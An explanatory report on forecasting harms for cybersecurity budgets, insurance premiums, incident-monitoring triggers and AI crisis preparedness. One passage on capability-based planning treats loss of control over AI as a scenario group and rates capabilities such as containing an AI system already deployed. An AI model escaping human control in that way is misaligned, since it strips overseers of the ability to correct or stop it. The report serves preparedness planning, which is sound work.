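In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a rule for how much a firm should spend on cybersecurity. In their model, an attack succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing more, and with a lower probability S(z, v) if it spends z. Each extra dollar lowers that probability by less than the one before, so the firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. For the two families of functions S that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected with no extra spending.

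The best amount can be much lower. Callegaro and colleagues use the curve

S = v / (1 + 0.1z)

with v = 65% and z in thousands of dollars. In their example, a firm faces about 61 attacks a year and loses $10,000 per breach, which makes an expected loss of $395,000. If the firm made a single investment at the start of the year, the best amount would be $53,000, or 13% of that loss, and attacks would then succeed about 10% of the time. A firm that expected only half as many attacks would spend $34,000. Its spending and losses together would come to $123,000 instead of $116,000, so halving the forecast raises the total cost by only 7%.

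Callegaro and colleagues extend the rule to a firm that can adjust its spending continuously as attacks arrive. The attacks follow a self-exciting process with a baseline of 27 a year, a branching ratio of 0.6 and an average delay of 24 days. The firm's protection loses 20% of its value a year as technology ages, and sudden large outlays cost extra. The best rate of spending at each moment depends on the time left in the year, the protection already in place and the current attack rate. Each attack raises the attack rate, so the firm then spends more.

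They measured how much this adaptive plan adds to the net benefit of spending, compared with simpler plans:

| Simpler plan | Gain from the adaptive plan |
|---|---|
| Best constant rate of spending | 2.6% to 15% |
| Poisson plan that expects 27 attacks a year | 7.6% to 11.4% |
| Poisson plan that expects 61 attacks a year | 0.04% to 0.6% |

The gain over constant spending is largest for firms that start with little protection. The two Poisson comparisons are for a firm that starts with only its baseline protection. The Poisson plan for 27 attacks is based only on the baseline attack rate and leaves out attacks triggered by earlier ones, while the plan for 61 uses the right average but leaves out clustering. The adaptive plan spends at nearly the same rate as the plan for 61 during quiet periods and much more during a burst. But for a firm that already plans for the right average number of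 attacks, modelling the bursts adds almost no benefit.

The gain is small partly because the firm's goal includes only average losses. A quick response would be worth more if a run of breaches could threaten the firm's survival. Callegaro and colleagues also assume that breaches are no more costly during a burst than at other times, and they chose plausible attack parameters instead of estimating them from a firm's records.

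They also found that firms should spend much more when the added risk of further attacks fades slowly after each attack. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clustering, because the faster fading they tested also cuts the branching ratio from 0.6 to 0.18 and roughly halves the number of attacks.

### Pricing insurance

An insurer can use the same model to set a premium by adding a margin for uncertainty to the expected loss. Callegaro and colleagues set the margin at 0.3 standard deviations, which gives a yearly premium of about $431,000 for the firm without extra security and $157,000 with the adaptive plan. If the attacks followed a Poisson process with the same average, the premium without extra security would be about $415,000, so clustering adds only 4%. Clustering matters more to an insurer whose clients all suffer the same burst of attacks, because pooling their risks would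 not average out the losses.

An error in the average number of attacks matters far more. An insurer that underestimates the average by 20% charges about 20% too little. But insurers that sell one-year policies can use their own claims to correct the price at each renewal. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists estimating insurance risk among the uses of incident reports. For AI-enabled fraud, claims data would be a better source than a news database if the claim form included a question about AI.

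Insurers also struggle to see how well their clients protect themselves. To address this, they can provide the security service themselves, or tie the premium to minimum protections and audit whether clients have them.

### Triggers for investigation and false alarms

A regulator could investigate any type of harm whose monthly count passes a fixed threshold. Suppose it tracks 24 types, the number of subdomains in MIT's classification, and each averages four reports a month. The table shows how often a threshold would be passed by chance, both if the counts followed a Poisson process and if their variance were twice the mean. The last column gives the chance of detecting a type whose true rate has just doubled, assuming the larger variance.

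| Reports in a month that trigger an investigation | False alarms a year, Poisson | False alarms a year, larger variance | Chance of catching a doubling in its first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 21 | 40% |
| 12 | 0.3 | 5 | 18% |

The right trigger depends on what an investigation costs. If one type of harm doubles each year, only about one alarm in twenty is real with the trigger at nine. Under the cost–loss rule, the regulator should investigate every alarm only if an investigation costs less than 5% of the harm it could prevent in a real case. Two days of phone calls might cost little enough, but a formal inquiry probably wouldn't. Abraham and colleagues leave the design of such triggers to future research, and suggest that regulators and civil-society groups may need different ones because a false alarm costs them different amounts.

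False alarms can also start in the press. In February 2026, Atherton titled one section of a roundup on the AI Incident Database's blog "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". The roundup covered 108 new entries, about a quarter of them scams, judging by their titles. Four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues, one of whom founded the database, point out that the "study" was an informal blog post. They think the headline shows how much the public wants such judgments.

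The batch contained whatever the database had added in three months, including an event from 2020, so it could not show that deepfake fraud had grown. Atherton wrote in the next roundup that the prominence of deepfake scams among new entries reflects their prominence in the news. The headline may still have been right. Gallup's survey, which implies about 1.8 million American victims of AI-related scams in 2025, supports it much better than the blog post did.

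### Responses tied to phases

Public-health agencies faced a similar problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to act on incomplete case counts. They declared phases, such as acceleration or decline, and matched measures to each. Abraham and colleagues propose the same for AI incidents, using their six phases from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated". An expert panel would declare the phase after looking at the statistics, because statistics alone had not been enough to identify the phases of driverless-car collisions.

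A harm with no recorded cases, or only a few, would get routine monitoring. One that was expanding rapidly, or had become endemic without effective controls, would be investigated immediately. Other possible measures include supervised testing, mandatory incident reports, audits and recertification.

The proposal also includes a table of the chances of moving from one phase to another. For example, if a rare harm had a 30% chance of moving to rapid expansion over the forecast period, then under the cost–loss rule a regulator should fund any preparation that costs less than 30% of the loss it would avoid. But estimating that chance for a real harm would require a history of similar harms that had changed phase, and few AI harms have a long enough record.

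Abraham and colleagues found that a diagnosis helps only where an institution can act on it. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended all its autonomous driving and regulators opened investigations. They could act because a few companies run these cars under government permits. Deepfake tools have no such owner, and programmers had copied them thousands of times on GitHub before any authority took charge. Nobody can recall software from anonymous users around the world.

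That contrast is overstated for fraud, because a scammer with a deepfake still has to reach victims and collect their money. Atherton's February roundup describes scams that rely on social networks' advertising systems and end in a money transfer. Advertising platforms and banks can block those steps without controlling the deepfake software.

In interviews that Mengesha and colleagues held for their classification method, people working on AI risk, including staff of government safety institutes, consistently wanted to know which harms were increasing. This information is most useful when someone would act differently because of it. Deepfake investment scams are therefore a strong candidate for monitoring, because banks and platforms could respond and the available data are too poor to classify the trend.

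### Emergency capacity without a forecast

For rare catastrophes, forecast probabilities may be too uncertain to use as triggers for action. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should then stop ranking risks by likelihood and ask what they would need to be able to do. It cites the influenza pandemic that topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Preparations for it did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

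Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or expected less than once in 100,000 years. By the cost–loss rule, a fixed probability floor makes sense only if losses are limited. A $1 million measure that would avoid $100 billion of damage is worth buying at any probability above one in 100,000, and a cheaper one with the same benefit would be worth buying at even lower probabilities.

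Their alternative starts from scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each group they choose scenarios that differ as much as possible, for instance in whether anyone intended the harm. For every scenario, they rate each government capability, such as containing an AI system already in use, on whether it would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether it has a substitute, and what harm it would do to others. A government can then pick the capabilities that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects.

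The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under every decision rule except one, which counted only measures able to change the outcome of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that lacked one of them might fail altogether.

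This method still relies on probabilities, because when every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios acts as an implicit forecast. The US government once derived a list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, and because 12 of them were about terrorism, the list leaned towards terrorism. The method also doesn't show when an expensive capability is worth buying. It gives the clearest guidance on cheap steps, such as naming a lead agency for each type of crisis, where C/L is so low that almost any plausible probability justifies acting.

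### Who uses such forecasts

There are very few published examples of an AI regulator, insurer, security agency or emergency planner acting on a forecast of AI incidents in 2025 or 2026. Neither the hackathon team's forecast nor the scenarios for the OECD monitor appears to have determined a budget, a premium or an emergency plan. Insurers and security agencies may have forecasts that they don't publish. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, adapting forecasting methods from fields such as aviation and shipping to AI is an unsolved problem.

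The closest official work does not use forecasts to make preparedness decisions. Two of the three researchers behind the OECD scenarios work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and they use the projections to argue that supervisors need a way to choose among reports. In June 2026, Britain's Government Office for Science published a set of possible worlds for 2030, but it did not forecast incidents. Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 response capabilities. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this assessment is currently the only way Britain prepares for a sudden AI crisis, because the national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk.

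Fraud units and insurers are the most likely to use these forecasts first. They plan about a year ahead, find out soon afterwards how many cases or claims arrived, and can correct mistakes when they set the next budget or premium.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast may look wrong afterwards because people acted on it. If a bank expects a wave of voice-cloning fraud and starts calling customers back before large transfers, some of the fraud will fail and the count will be lower than forecast. A forecaster can allow for this by stating which defences the forecast assumes and recording when they change. If the bank introduces the checks in some regions before others, the regions still waiting show roughly what would have happened without them.

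Forecasts can also raise the number of recorded incidents. For example, the OECD's AI incidents monitor includes an entry, *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026), based on a news story in which experts expected AI scams to surge that year. One entry barely changes the total, but warnings also prompt victims to report incidents and journalists to look for them.

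Suppose 10,000 harmful events occur each year and a regulator receives reports of 1,000 of them. After seeing a forecast of growth, the regulator advertises its hotline, and the share reported rises to 12%. The next year it receives 1,200 reports, although the number of harmful events has not changed. The forecast seems to have come true, and anyone who extends the trend will predict 1,440 reports for the third year and ask for more staff.

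The count can also fall because people stop sending reports, which Cebrian and colleagues warn may happen when reports get no response. A supervisor that always handled experts' reports first would then receive fewer and fewer from the public, and could mistake the drop for an improvement in safety. Handling a small random share of reports each year, whatever their priority, would direct some attention to problems that the ranking misses. A yearly survey of the public would help show whether harm itself had changed.
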